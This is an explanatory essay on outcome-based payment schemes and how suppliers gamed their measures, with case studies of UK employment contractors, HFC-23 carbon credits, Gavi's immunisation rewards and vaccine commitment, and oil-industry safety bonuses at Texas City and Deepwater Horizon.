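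The drawback is that the measured difference is noisy. With 1,000 people in each group and about 40% of them finding work, chance alone can easily move it by four percentage points in either direction. A contractor that actually raised employment by three points, and should therefore earn £180,000, might receive nothing or more than £400,000. Holmström's formula implies a weaker incentive when the measure is this noisy and the supplier dislikes risk. The government also has to refuse help to the comparison group, which is hard to defend when the service is meant for everyone who needs it.

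A buyer could instead estimate the baseline. The Department did roughly this by guessing how many people would find work with no programme and setting its minimum performance level 10% higher. For jobseekers aged 25 and over, the 33% minimum implies that it expected 30% to find work unaided. Among the first groups to complete the programme, 27% found work. The guess was probably too high, which is a likelier explanation than two years of help making people less employable, and unclaimed jobs may account for some of the gap. The economy later recovered, and by September 2019 the programme stood at 119% of its minimum level. Kay and Marlow caution that this measures success against a commercial target and does not show whether the programme worked.

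The Department referred clients at random to the contractors in an area, so no contractor could gain an advantage by attracting easier people. Apart from luck, a difference between their job rates therefore reflected what they did for their clients, which gave the Department a sound measure of their relative impact. From August 2013 it used these differences to send more referrals to the stronger contractor in an area. The comparison does not show whether any contractor does better than no service at all, and a contractor can still come out ahead while giving its hardest cases little help. But the comparison costs almost nothing to run, and nobody has to go without help.

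## Greenhouse gas credits that rewarded making more of the gas

Chemical plants that earned greenhouse gas credits for destroying a waste gas could influence the baseline used to calculate their credits. The British contractors could not change the government's guess of how many jobseekers would find work unaided. A plant's baseline was the amount of gas it would have released without the scheme, which regulators estimated from how much the plant had been making.

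The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) was part of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty. It gave projects in developing countries one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that they kept out of the atmosphere. Governments and companies in industrialised countries could buy these credits instead of cutting their own emissions. A credit for a reduction that never happened therefore let the buyer emit a tonne with nothing to offset it.

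### A by-product worth more than the product

HCFC-22 is a refrigerant and a raw material for non-stick plastics. Making it produces a small amount of another gas, HFC-23, which factories in developing countries vented into the air. The Kyoto rules counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on a 1990s estimate of how much it warms the planet over a century, so destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits. According to *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects from the Clean Development Mechanism* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016), 19 projects had earned 540 million credits this way by July 2015. That was about a third of all the credits the CDM had issued.

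At a by-product rate of 3%, a plant makes 30 kg of HFC-23 with every tonne of HCFC-22. Destroying it earns 0.03 × 11,700 = 351 credits, worth €3,510 at €10 each. Schneider, Graichen and Matz (2005) reported in *Implications of the CDM on other Conventions* that a tonne of HCFC-22 sold for $1,100 to $2,400, and cited a destruction cost of $4 to $6 per kg of HFC-23, including the equipment, or $120 to $180 for the 30 kg. A euro was worth more than a dollar at the time, so destroying the HFC-23 could earn more than selling the HCFC-22. A plant that kept most of the credit revenue could have profited even if it gave the HCFC-22 away.

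Not every plant stood to gain that much. Schneider and colleagues calculated net revenue under three scenarios with different credit prices, by-product rates and shares of the credits going to the plant. It was 11% of the price of HCFC-22 in the lowest scenario, 103% in the middle one and 458% in the highest. China, which had most of the plants, also took 65% of the credit revenue in tax. That would leave a Chinese plant about €1,230 of the €3,510, still roughly equal to the low end of the price range for a tonne of the refrigerant.

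A plant could increase this income by making more HCFC-22, or by running its process less efficiently so that each tonne yielded more HFC-23 as a by-product. Raising the by-product rate by one percentage point was worth €1,170 per tonne of HCFC-22. Making more HCFC-22 would also harm the climate directly, because it is a greenhouse gas, and would damage the ozone layer.

### Two caps, and plants that ran up to them

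The CDM's board knew of these dangers early, and between August 2004 and February 2005 it restricted the credits to existing plants so that nobody would build a refrigerant factory to earn credits from its waste. It also capped the by-product rate that a plant could claim at 3% or the plant's lowest annual rate over three years between 2000 and 2004, whichever was lower. A second cap limited how much HCFC-22 output could count towards credits, and was set at the plant's highest annual output in those years. A plant with a lowest rate of 2.5% and a highest output of 10,000 tonnes could earn credits for at most 250 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, or about 2.9 million credits.

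These caps limited how far a plant could inflate its credits, but plants still had a reason to produce up to the limit. The scheme also became public in 2003, before the baseline years ended in 2004, so a plant could raise its future allowance by making more gas in the meantime. Munnings and colleagues cite earlier research that found signs of plants doing this.

Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request to tighten the crediting rules, drew on 163 monitoring reports from the registered plants. Before the credits began, the plants' by-product rates ranged from 1.64% to 5.44%. After they began, 11 of the 17 plants that had received credits held their rates at or just above their individual caps. So many plants are very unlikely to have settled there by chance. Another plant ran below its cap in its first reporting period and above it in every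 later one.

The crediting rules also affected output. One plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its annual limit, then cut production or shut down, and started again on 1 May, the first day of its new crediting year. However, two plants produced less than their limits for several years.

The most direct evidence comes from periods when plants could not earn credits. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 in these periods than when they could earn credits for destroying it. He also concluded that the CDM's rules seemed to be the main influence on total HCFC-22 output. Carbon Market Watch identified two plants, one in Mexico and one in China, that used up their annual allowance and then went a whole reporting period without credits. Both lowered their by-product rates well below their caps. One plant's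 rate fell to 1.1%, although neither had reported an annual rate below 1.6% between 2002 and 2004. Two periods are a small sample, but together with the rates clustered at the caps, they make a good case that operators could choose how much HFC-23 to make.

### Russian plants after the caps came off

Joint Implementation, a parallel Kyoto scheme for countries with their own emissions targets, provides a better test because two Russian projects, at chemical works in Perm and Kirovo-Chepetsk, dropped the caps on a known date. Both sites made HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an insulating gas used in electrical equipment. The rules counted SF6 as 23,900 times as potent as carbon dioxide. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes what happened, drawing on an article that Schneider and Kollmuss published in *Nature Climate Change*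 the same year.

For 2008 and 2009, the two projects calculated their credits under the CDM's rules, including the caps. In June 2011 they switched to a method without caps and backdated it to January 2010. Starting in the second quarter of 2011, waste generation jumped to levels neither site had reported before, and it stayed high. Credits were selling for more than €10 at the time. Sberbank, the state-owned bank that helped run the Russian scheme, issued 8.2 million credits to the chemical firm Halopolymer in July 2011, according to The Moscow Times' *Carbon Credit Deals Seeing Controversy* (2011).

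A third project, covering SF6 at Perm, never had caps. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste SF6 there rose from 2% of the useful product to 16.9% between 2008 and 2010. Across both gases and both sites, most of the increase in waste gas came from higher waste rates and little from higher output, so stronger demand for the products cannot explain it.

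Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66% to 79% of those issued for periods without caps. That implies a total of about 42 million credits for these periods, of which 9 to 14 million represented real reductions.

Russia had little reason to stop this. A country that issued credits had to give up an equal number of its own emission allowances, which should have made it careful about issuing them. But Russian industry had shrunk after the Soviet collapse, so the country could easily meet its Kyoto target and had allowances to spare (Yeo 2015, *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*).

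The auditing firms did not stop it either. One firm approved project documents stating that the two sites had destroyed some of their HFC-23 before the projects began. Another later approved revised documents stating that they had destroyed none. The second firm also approved monitoring data in which a plant burned more HFC-23 than it had made.

Kollmuss told the BBC that researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the timing, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*. Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the accusation that many of the projects had broken the rules. He said that auditors had validated all of them and that they had been shown to be additional, meaning that they would not have gone ahead without the credits. Kollmuss and colleagues largely accept that the projects at these plants were additional, because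 destroying HFC-23 or SF6 earns nothing unless somebody pays for it, but an additional project can still receive three times as many credits as it has earned.

### Counting the reductions that earned nothing

A strict baseline leaves some real reductions uncredited, whereas critics of the CDM had concentrated on credits for reductions that never happened. Suppose two plants can each claim credit for 250 tonnes of HFC-23, and both destroy all they make. Without the scheme, the first would have released only 200 tonnes, so 50 tonnes of its credits correspond to no reduction. The second would have released 300 tonnes, so it destroys 50 tonnes without credit. Together, the plants receive credit for 500 tonnes and reduce emissions by 500 tonnes.

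Munnings and colleagues estimated both quantities for 12 plants, 11 in China and one in Mexico, from 2006 to 2013. Nobody knows what these plants would have released without the CDM, so the researchers used three scenarios. The low one assumes that plants would gradually have installed destruction equipment anyway, and the high one that emissions would have kept growing. In the middle one, emissions grow by 4.6% a year until 2007 and then level off. These are the results for the rules as the CDM most likely operated, including gaming of the baseline years:

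| Tonnes of HFC-23 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credited and real | 30,043 | 35,601 | 41,339 |
| Credited but not real | 11,484 | 5,926 | 187 |
| Real but not credited | 3,507 | 5,941 | 34,187 |
| Net increase in emissions | 7,977 | −15 | −34,000 |

In the middle scenario, the two errors cancel out almost exactly. Munnings and colleagues consider this the likely outcome and argue that bans based on the assumption that these credits mostly did not represent real emission cuts are probably unfounded.

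Their comparison is in tonnes of HFC-23, so it understates the credits' benefit. Scientists later raised their estimate of the gas's warming effect from 11,700 to 14,800 times that of carbon dioxide, but plants still received 11,700 credits a tonne. At the higher figure, net emissions fall by the equivalent of about 130 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in the middle scenario and are roughly unchanged even in the low scenario.

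This is a good defence of the CDM projects against the charge that they raised global emissions on average. The projects also got the gas destroyed. Every eligible plant joined, despite the Chinese tax, and Munnings and colleagues know of no plant in a developing country that installed the equipment without the CDM. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (*Nature Communications*, 2024) is less favourable, estimating that 68% of HFC-23 credits represented real reductions, compared with 86% in the middle scenario. But it puts the share for all the credits it examined at less than 16%, so HFC-23 credits were still among the better purchases.

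The defence depends on a growth rate that nobody could observe. The middle scenario follows a suggestion by one expert on HFC-23 emissions, Archie McCulloch. If the two plants that nearly stopped production when they reached their limits would have released nothing without the CDM, the middle scenario changes from balance to a net increase of 2,736 tonnes of HFC-23. The high scenario also fits poorly with the monitoring reports. It assumes that plants would have kept expanding without credits, yet several plants that had credits stopped at or just above the maximum production eligible for them.

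In the middle scenario, the strict rules would have given the atmosphere a net benefit of 5,129 tonnes of HFC-23 without gaming. Gaming cancelled all of that benefit, so the balance does not show that gaming was harmless. The study does not cover the Russian plants, which had no such benefit to offset any gaming after they dropped the caps.

### Tighter rules and a ban

Buyers also paid far more than it cost to destroy the gas. At €10 each, 540 million credits come to €5.4 billion. Munnings and colleagues put equipment costs at about $13.6 million a plant, or roughly $260 million for 19 plants. Carbon Market Watch put running costs at about 8 cents a credit, or about $43 million in total.

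A later version of the CDM's rules lowered the maximum by-product rate to 1%, which still pays €1,170 for each tonne of HCFC-22 at €10 a credit. Carbon Market Watch had proposed 0.2%, which would pay €234. No plant had come close to a rate that low, so none could have earned more by making extra waste. A plant with a true rate of 3% would still have found it worthwhile to destroy the gas, because the running cost was about $28 per tonne of HCFC-22.

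Calel (2011), in a comment also titled *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, doubted that a board could stick to stricter rules. Suppose a plant makes HFC-23 only to earn credits, and the board knows it. The plant will vent the gas unless the board pays for its destruction. A board that cares about the climate will therefore pay, and the plant can count on this before it makes the gas. Calel favoured either making refusals binding or funding the equipment directly. His prediction was too strong, since the board refused to credit new plants, but those plants were then not paid to destroy their gas.

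The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No. 550/2011* (2011) barred companies in the EU's emissions trading system from using HFC-23 credits from January 2013, with a grace period until the end of April for existing projects. The Commission adopted it in June 2011, the same month that the Russian projects dropped their caps. New Zealand imposed a similar ban. Without buyers, plants could save running costs by venting the gas again, and Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that this would release the equivalent of 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. China and India pledged to keep destroying the gas as domestic policy, according to *Emissions of one of the worst greenhouse gases “a climate crime of epic proportions”* by the environmental campaign group EIA. EIA later called on China to make a renewed effort after new findings on the country's HFC-23 emissions.

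A buyer who pays for an improvement pays a price p for each unit of B − E, where B is the baseline and E is the supplier's actual emissions. If the supplier can raise B by one unit for less than p, it profits from doing so. Within its caps, a CDM plant could make and destroy an extra tonne of HFC-23 for a few thousand dollars and collect €117,000. The buyer can prevent this by setting the baseline from records made before anyone knew about the scheme, or by using one benchmark for the whole industry that no single supplier can move. It can also pay for a level of emissions instead of an improvement, such as by paying a fixed annual fee to any plant that releases no HFC-23. Plants that would have destroyed their gas anyway also receive the fee, but no plant can increase it by making more gas. A buyer who pays an AI developer for safety also has to choose between paying for an improvement and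 paying for a level.

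## Two ways Gavi paid for immunisation

Gavi is an alliance of donors, UN agencies and vaccine manufacturers that pays for immunisation in low-income countries. Under Immunisation Services Support (ISS), which dates from 2000, it paid governments a fixed sum for each additional child they reported as immunised, so a government could earn more just by reporting a larger number. In 2009 Gavi launched an advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccine, which paid manufacturers a subsidised price for doses that met a published standard and that countries ordered. Gavi wanted both schemes to protect children, but it paid for reported immunisations under ISS and for delivered doses under the commitment.

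### Twenty dollars for each extra child

ISS paid $20 for each additional child who received a third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP3). A child has to come back twice to get the third dose, so DTP3 is a reasonable guide to whether a country's clinics work month after month. Governments could spend the money largely as they chose. The usual argument for this freedom in outcome-based payment is that a health ministry knows better than a donor whether it needs nurses or refrigerators.

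The number came from the governments' own records. According to Gavi, its board chose this source because managers needed figures quickly and because the board wanted to strengthen national record-keeping instead of building a parallel system.

The main safeguard was a data quality audit. Outside auditors visited a sample of clinics, recounted the doses in their registers and tally sheets, and compared the result with the number reported. A country could collect rewards if the recount reached at least 80% of the reported figure. The audit could expose a district office that had inflated its clinics' numbers, but it was much less likely to catch a nurse who ticked the sheet for children who never came, because the recount would include those ticks.

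The 80% threshold also applied to the total, whereas Gavi paid for the change in the total. Suppose a country immunised 500,000 children in the baseline year and 520,000 this year, but reports 650,000. The auditors recount 520,000, which is 80% of the reported figure, so the country passes. It has claimed 150,000 additional children when there were 20,000, so the claim is worth $3 million instead of $400,000.

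### Children claimed and children found

*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim and colleagues, 2008) compared the reports with household surveys, in which interviewers ask mothers about their children's vaccinations and look at vaccination cards. Up to 2006, the 51 countries receiving ISS payments reported 13.9 million additional children immunised. The estimate from the surveys was 7.4 million, with an uncertainty range of 5.7 to 9.2 million. At $20 a child, that estimate justified about $150 million, but Gavi had paid $290 million, or about $39 for each additional child.

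The University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), a summary by the researchers' own institute, reports that six countries overstated their increase about fourfold, ten more than doubled it, 23 overstated it by less, and eight understated it. In Niger and Mali, coverage was almost 100% in official figures but closer to 50% in surveys.

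Stephen Lim said that the researchers did not know why the national figures were so far off, but suggested that clinics might keep poor records or that health workers might feel pressure to meet their supervisors' targets. If each of 1,000 clinics rounds its count up by 50 children, the ministry can add up the returns honestly and still claim $1 million too much, and it has little reason to look for the error.

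Gavi objected that surveys tend to produce lower figures, perhaps because they depend on mothers remembering when and how often their children were vaccinated. WHO and UNICEF stood by their coverage estimates, which combine official reports with surveys and other evidence. Gavi's objection has some merit. *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* lists two surveys of Pakistan that put DTP3 coverage for 2012 at 65% and 81%. In the survey with the lower figure, half of the children counted as immunised had no card to prove it.

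Survey respondents would have to forget a large share of immunisations to account for the whole discrepancy, though. At the end of the period, official reports put global coverage at 90% and surveys put it at 74%. If the official figure was right, the surveys missed about 18% of immunised children. Correcting the 7.4 million for the same rate of forgetting gives 9.0 million, still nearly 5 million fewer than governments had claimed.

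Lim and colleagues also found that the gap between official and survey coverage widened significantly when countries joined ISS, after allowing for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide trends. A steady tendency among survey respondents to forget vaccinations would not explain this change. Some other pressure to report progress could have begun at the same time, but the payments are the most obvious explanation.

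Gavi suspended further ISS payments and reviewed the countries with the largest discrepancies. Development Today's *GAVI halts reward payments. Study reveals bogus vaccine reporting* (2008) reported the freeze within a week of the study's publication. Gavi also invited Christopher Murray, who co-wrote the study, to join a task team already reviewing its use of data. Murray wanted donors to make independent measurement a condition of funding. Gavi pointed out that the study had found no misuse of the money, and that an evaluation Gavi commissioned in 2007 had credited ISS with raising immunisation rates.

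A later study, *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?*, used household surveys to check for misreporting and estimated that Gavi's support raised DTP vaccination in the countries it supported by about 8 percentage points, with a range of 2 to 14. The estimate covers all of Gavi's support, so it doesn't show how much the $20 payments contributed.

### How the advance market commitment worked

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007, WHO estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. A vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but it was expensive and covered the strains common in rich countries. Vaccines against the strains common in poor countries were in late-stage trials.

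*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes why manufacturers might have built too few vaccine factories. Once a firm has built an expensive vaccine plant, the buyer can bargain the price down towards the cost of making each dose. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A firm that expects it builds a small plant or none at all. An advance market commitment is a promise, made before the firm invests, to pay a set subsidy if the firm delivers a suitable product.

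Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Before a supplier could earn any of it, its vaccine had to obtain WHO prequalification, the check on quality, safety and efficacy that UN agencies require before they buy. An independent assessment committee then decided whether the vaccine met the target product profile, a published list of minimum requirements that included the strains covered and the packaging. Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* shows that the older vaccine did not meet the profile, and that Cuba could not get the scheme's prices because it planned to use that vaccine.

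UNICEF, which buys vaccines for Gavi, then invited manufacturers to bid for ten-year supply contracts. The donors were aiming for 200 million doses a year, so a firm that committed to supply 30 million a year secured 30/200 of the fund, or $225 million. It received this as a top-up of $3.50 a dose on a base price of no more than $3.50, so its first doses earned up to $7 each. The $225 million covered the top-up on about 64 million doses, or 21% of the 300 million in the contract. The firm had to supply the rest at the base price, called the tail price. Over the whole contract, it would receive at most $4.25 a dose on average.

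Tying the subsidy to capacity was important because it gave firms a reason to build larger plants. Suppose the donors had offered $3.50 on every dose until the $1.5 billion ran out, and only one firm had a vaccine. If its plant made 30 million doses a year, the firm would collect the whole fund in about 14 years. Doubling the plant's capacity would cut that to about seven years, but getting the same money sooner might not justify the cost of a second production line. Under the contracts, a firm that committed to twice the capacity received twice the subsidy. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) add in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* that the best design depends heavily on how close the product is to completion, and that capacity is the main problem for a vaccine in late trials.

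Manufacturers still depended on countries placing orders, because Gavi's standard guarantee covered only 20%, 15% and 10% of doses in the first three years of a contract. Governments also had to pay part of the tail price, starting at $0.20 a dose, and Gavi paid the rest.

This co-payment was a second test of quality. A vaccine might meet every item in the profile and still be awkward to store or unsuited to local needs. If countries didn't want it, the donors paid almost nothing. Kremer and colleagues think such a test matters most for products that are years away, because nobody can specify them fully in advance. For example, a firm might develop a good malaria vaccine that countries no longer need because someone has wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease.

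For a product as well understood as pneumococcal vaccine, the test may have done more harm than good. India did not join until 2017, and then only in five states. Kremer and colleagues calculate that full adoption there would have increased the number of children immunised by about 53%. They do not claim that the $0.20 co-payment kept India out, but even on the assumptions least favourable to a free vaccine, abolishing the co-payment everywhere would have been worthwhile if it gave a 9% chance of bringing India in.

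### Uptake and deaths averted

GSK's vaccine received WHO prequalification in March 2010 and the committee's approval in April. Pfizer's received both in August. Nicaragua began using Pfizer's vaccine that December, and most eligible countries followed within five years:

| Year | Doses bought (millions) | Countries using an eligible vaccine | Children covered in Gavi's 73 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
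| 2010 | 7 | 1 | 1% |
| 2012 | 58 | 24 | 9% |
| 2014 | 100 | 46 | 28% |
| 2016 | 164 | 57 | 43% |
| 2018 | 149 | 59 | 48% |

By the end of 2019, 60 countries had introduced the vaccine. Purchases fell 14% in 2020, to 139 million doses, according to Precision Vaccinations (2021).

Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* estimated that the vaccines had prevented 230,000 to 290,000 deaths of young children by 2015. Kremer and colleagues estimated that they had saved 700,000 lives by early 2020. Gavi's annual report gives the same figure as a projection of deaths that the vaccine's continued spread would avert. These are all estimates of the vaccine's effect, and attributing them to the commitment would require assuming that poor countries would otherwise have gone without the vaccine.

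### What the $1.5 billion changed

Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the scheme, accept that nobody knows what would have happened without it. Their best evidence is a comparison with rotavirus vaccine, which protects against a severe form of diarrhoea. Gavi supported that vaccine over roughly the same years but without an advance commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for pneumococcal vaccine than for rotavirus vaccine, and shortages were less severe. They estimate that if pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it and over 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

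This is only one comparison, and the two vaccines differed in more than their funding. The speed measure is a ratio of coverage in Gavi's countries to coverage worldwide, so slow adoption elsewhere makes Gavi's countries look faster. A second outside evaluation for Gavi, completed in 2021, also concluded that the scheme had accelerated uptake, but that demand could plausibly have been high anyway because the disease was so common and deadly.

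The commitment could have been worth its cost even if it caused only part of the difference. By the end of 2019, Gavi had allocated $1.24 billion of the fund. That is about $100 for each of the 12 million years of healthy life, on top of the ordinary cost of the doses. If the commitment caused only a quarter of the difference, the cost rises to about $400 per year of healthy life, which is still reasonable by the standards of global health.

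The case that the commitment sped up research is much weaker. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argues that Gavi chose a disease for which one vaccine existed and others were already in development. The dates support this. GSK launched its vaccine in Europe in 2009, the year the scheme began, so it must already have spent many years developing it. Two vaccines were eligible in 2010, and there were still two at the end of 2019.

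*How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, a forum post, credits the scheme with speeding up both development and distribution by around five years. The rotavirus comparison supports that figure only for distribution. Kremer and colleagues don't claim more than that, since they describe the vaccine as close to completion and capacity as the problem to solve. But faster development was the first of the scheme's four official objectives, so MSF can fairly say the scheme failed to achieve it.

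### Price, speed and the number of suppliers

The manufacturers earned the subsidy on eligible doses within their contracts, but nothing extra for charging less or building more capacity than they had promised. They also had no reason to want a third supplier. The scheme's managers had to handle price, speed and competition through the contract terms, and these goals often conflicted.

MSF's main complaint is about price. The designers set the ceiling of $3.50 a dose without good information on the firms' costs, and Pfizer and GSK lowered their prices by only about 15% in a decade. In 2020 the Serum Institute of India entered at $2.00, when the previous low was $2.90. The contracts up to 2019 covered 1.65 billion doses, so every 50 cents in the price of a dose added up to about $825 million.

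Kremer and colleagues reply that the relevant figure is the lowest price the firms would have accepted, which may be well above the cost of making a dose. A firm has to recover the cost of its plant, and it may fear that a low price for Gavi will lead richer countries to demand one too; the United States was paying $137 a dose. Offering too much would merely waste some money, but offering too little would leave children without a vaccine that saved a year of healthy life for only $83.

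They put numbers on this by comparing $3.50 with $2.00. The lower price is better only if the risk that the firms walk away is small enough, and how small depends on what else the savings could buy:

| Cost of saving a year of healthy life by other means | Highest acceptable risk of refusal at $2.00 |
|---|---|
| $1,638 | 1.5% |
| $500 | 5.4% |
| $150 | 25.4% |

The defence is strong in the first row and fairly weak in the last. It is debatable which row applies to Gavi, because a buyer of cheap childhood vaccines may have had very good alternatives. Pneumococcal vaccine accounted for about 43% of Gavi's vaccine spending from 2016 to 2020, according to *Development strategy and lessons learned for a 10-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine (PNEUMOSIL®)*. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the firms would probably have accepted less than $3.50, since both continued to participate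 when prices fell.

The scheme also gave up some speed to encourage competition. Gavi's *1st supply agreements* records that UNICEF repeatedly ordered less than the forecast demand to keep part of the fund for later entrants. The first contracts covered 60 million doses a year and 30% of the fund. Pfizer and GSK expanded capacity only to the quantities in their contracts, and demand exceeded the early forecasts. MSF puts the resulting shortages at up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014. The shortages delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries, and an estimated 26 million children were born without access to it.

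The reserved money eventually helped attract a third supplier. The Serum Institute won a contract for 10 million doses a year and $75 million, or 5% of the fund, though it had also received substantial direct funding for its research. By then Pfizer and GSK held 82% of the money. Buying faster at the start would probably have protected more children sooner, but it would have left less to offer a new supplier, and Gavi might have kept paying $2.90.

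### Who counted

Pneumococcal doses were much harder to fake than immunised children. A government claiming ISS money supplied the count that its own payment depended on, and false entries in a register are easy to make. The vaccines themselves were equally good indicators. A real third dose of DTP also protects a child, so paying for DTP3 was well aligned with what Gavi wanted.

A vaccine manufacturer's sales depended on four other parties, not on its own reports of success. WHO examined the product, the committee compared it with the profile, UNICEF placed the order, and a health ministry had to request the vaccine and pay part of the price. To sell worthless doses, a manufacturer would have had to build a plant and then get the product past all four. The profile also described the vaccine itself, which clinical trials had already shown to protect children, so the manufacturer had little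 unmeasured quality to neglect.

Deliveries also provide a check on coverage reports, because children cannot receive more doses than were delivered. By the end of 2018, Gavi's scheme had bought 861 million doses, enough to give 287 million children three doses each. Gavi counted 184 million children vaccinated, which is plausible after allowing for waste, unused stock and incomplete courses.

But a delivered dose may sit in a warehouse, and the manufacturers' payments depended on sales, not on whether children received the doses. To count the children vaccinated, Gavi still needed the same kinds of records and surveys that had been in dispute under ISS. In 2018 purchases fell because a survey had found that fewer children in Nigeria were getting the vaccine than earlier estimates suggested, and the country needed fewer doses than planners had assumed.

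## Oil industry bonuses for low injury rates

Oil companies have long tied safety bonuses to the number of workers hurt. Injuries are easy to count, but the accidents that the companies most need to prevent barely affect the count. Specialists distinguish occupational, or personal, safety from process safety. Occupational safety concerns falls, cuts, vehicle accidents and other events that usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means keeping flammable or toxic material under control through sound design, maintenance, working alarms and trained operators. When it fails, a refinery may explode or a well may have a blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil and gas.

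The usual indicator is the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked. A hundred full-time employees work about that many hours in a year, so a rate of 1.0 means roughly one case a year per 100 workers. A case is generally recordable if it needs medical treatment beyond first aid or keeps someone from doing their normal job. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) describes TRIR as the primary measure of safety performance for nearly 50 years. The official American rate leaves out deaths. BP and the drilling company Transocean included deaths in their own rates, but a death raised the rate no more than a cut that needed stitches did.

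Oil companies include injury rates in their bonus formulas, and many also use them to choose contractors, rejecting bidders whose rate is above a set limit.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without draining any, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contract workers in and around nearby trailers and injured 180 others. Financial losses exceeded $1.5 billion, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

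The refinery had a very low injury rate. In July 2004, its managers told a visiting executive that the rate was the best ever. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might be the best ever. But three workers died at the site in 2004, and 23 died there in the 30 years before the explosion.

Half of the refinery's bonus plan depended on costs and 10% on safety. For 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure in the plan was the recordable injury rate. Senior managers' pay also depended on individual contracts, which covered deaths, days lost, recordable injuries and vehicle accidents, but not process safety. The refinery's process safety staff tracked equipment inspections, relief valve tests and overdue fixes that managers had agreed to make after audits and incidents, but none of this affected anyone's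 bonus.

BP's bonus formula counted the completion of action items until 2003, when BP removed that measure. The refinery completed 95% of them on time in 2002 and 79% in 2004, and its process safety manager linked the fall to the change in the formula. This looks like effort diversion, and it is the closest the case comes to a before-and-after test, but it is weak evidence because the refinery was under heavy pressure to cut costs in the same years. The 95% may also be too high. Investigators found that staff had ticked off critical steps in the startup procedure without doing them, and staff could have closed action items the same way.

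Dropping the injury rate from the bonus formula would have left most of the pressure in place, because costs counted for five times as much as injuries. The rate probably did more damage by misleading the people who set the bonuses. BP's refining executives considered intervening at Texas City but decided not to because injury rates had improved. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, also concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, so it gave less attention to plants that might explode.

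Consultants who surveyed the workforce shortly before the explosion found that workers thought their managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophe. They explained that injuries counted for or against the current managers, while the consequences of skimping on equipment might come later, under different managers.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board listed the focus on injury rates in goals and rewards among its organisational findings, along with cost-cutting, worn equipment and weak oversight by BP's directors. On the Board's recommendation, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker and usually called the Baker Panel, separately reviewed all five of BP's American refineries. It found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, and that other companies measured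 process safety in the same way. Its charter excluded the causes of the explosion, and it lacked enough information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects. Neither body estimated what would have happened under a different bonus formula, so the claim that the bonuses caused the explosion goes beyond their findings.

### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig that Transocean owned and operated for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010 a blowout caused an explosion that killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees, and set off the largest offshore oil spill in American history. Managers from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without anyone missing a day of work because of an injury.

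A year later, Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been the best year for safety in its history, as measured by its safety statistics. Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, wrote that those statistics ignored the 11 deaths. By the company's own account, its method did count deaths, which is a more serious criticism of the method. Transocean (2011) explained the calculation in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. Safety made up 25% of each executive's target bonus, divided equally between two measures:

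| Measure | Target | Result for 2010 | Payout by formula | Payout awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable incident rate | 0.73 | 0.74 | 95.2% | 0% |
| Potential severity rate | 38.0 | 35.4 | 134.8% | 134.8% |
| Safety overall | | | 115% | 67.4% |

The potential severity rate was a sensible attempt to fix the main flaw in the recordable rate. It scored each incident by the harm it could have done, from 1 point for minor first aid to 30 for a death, so a heavy tool that fell from a great height still scored highly even if it missed everyone. The manager responsible for the rig filled in the form, and the company reviewed it.

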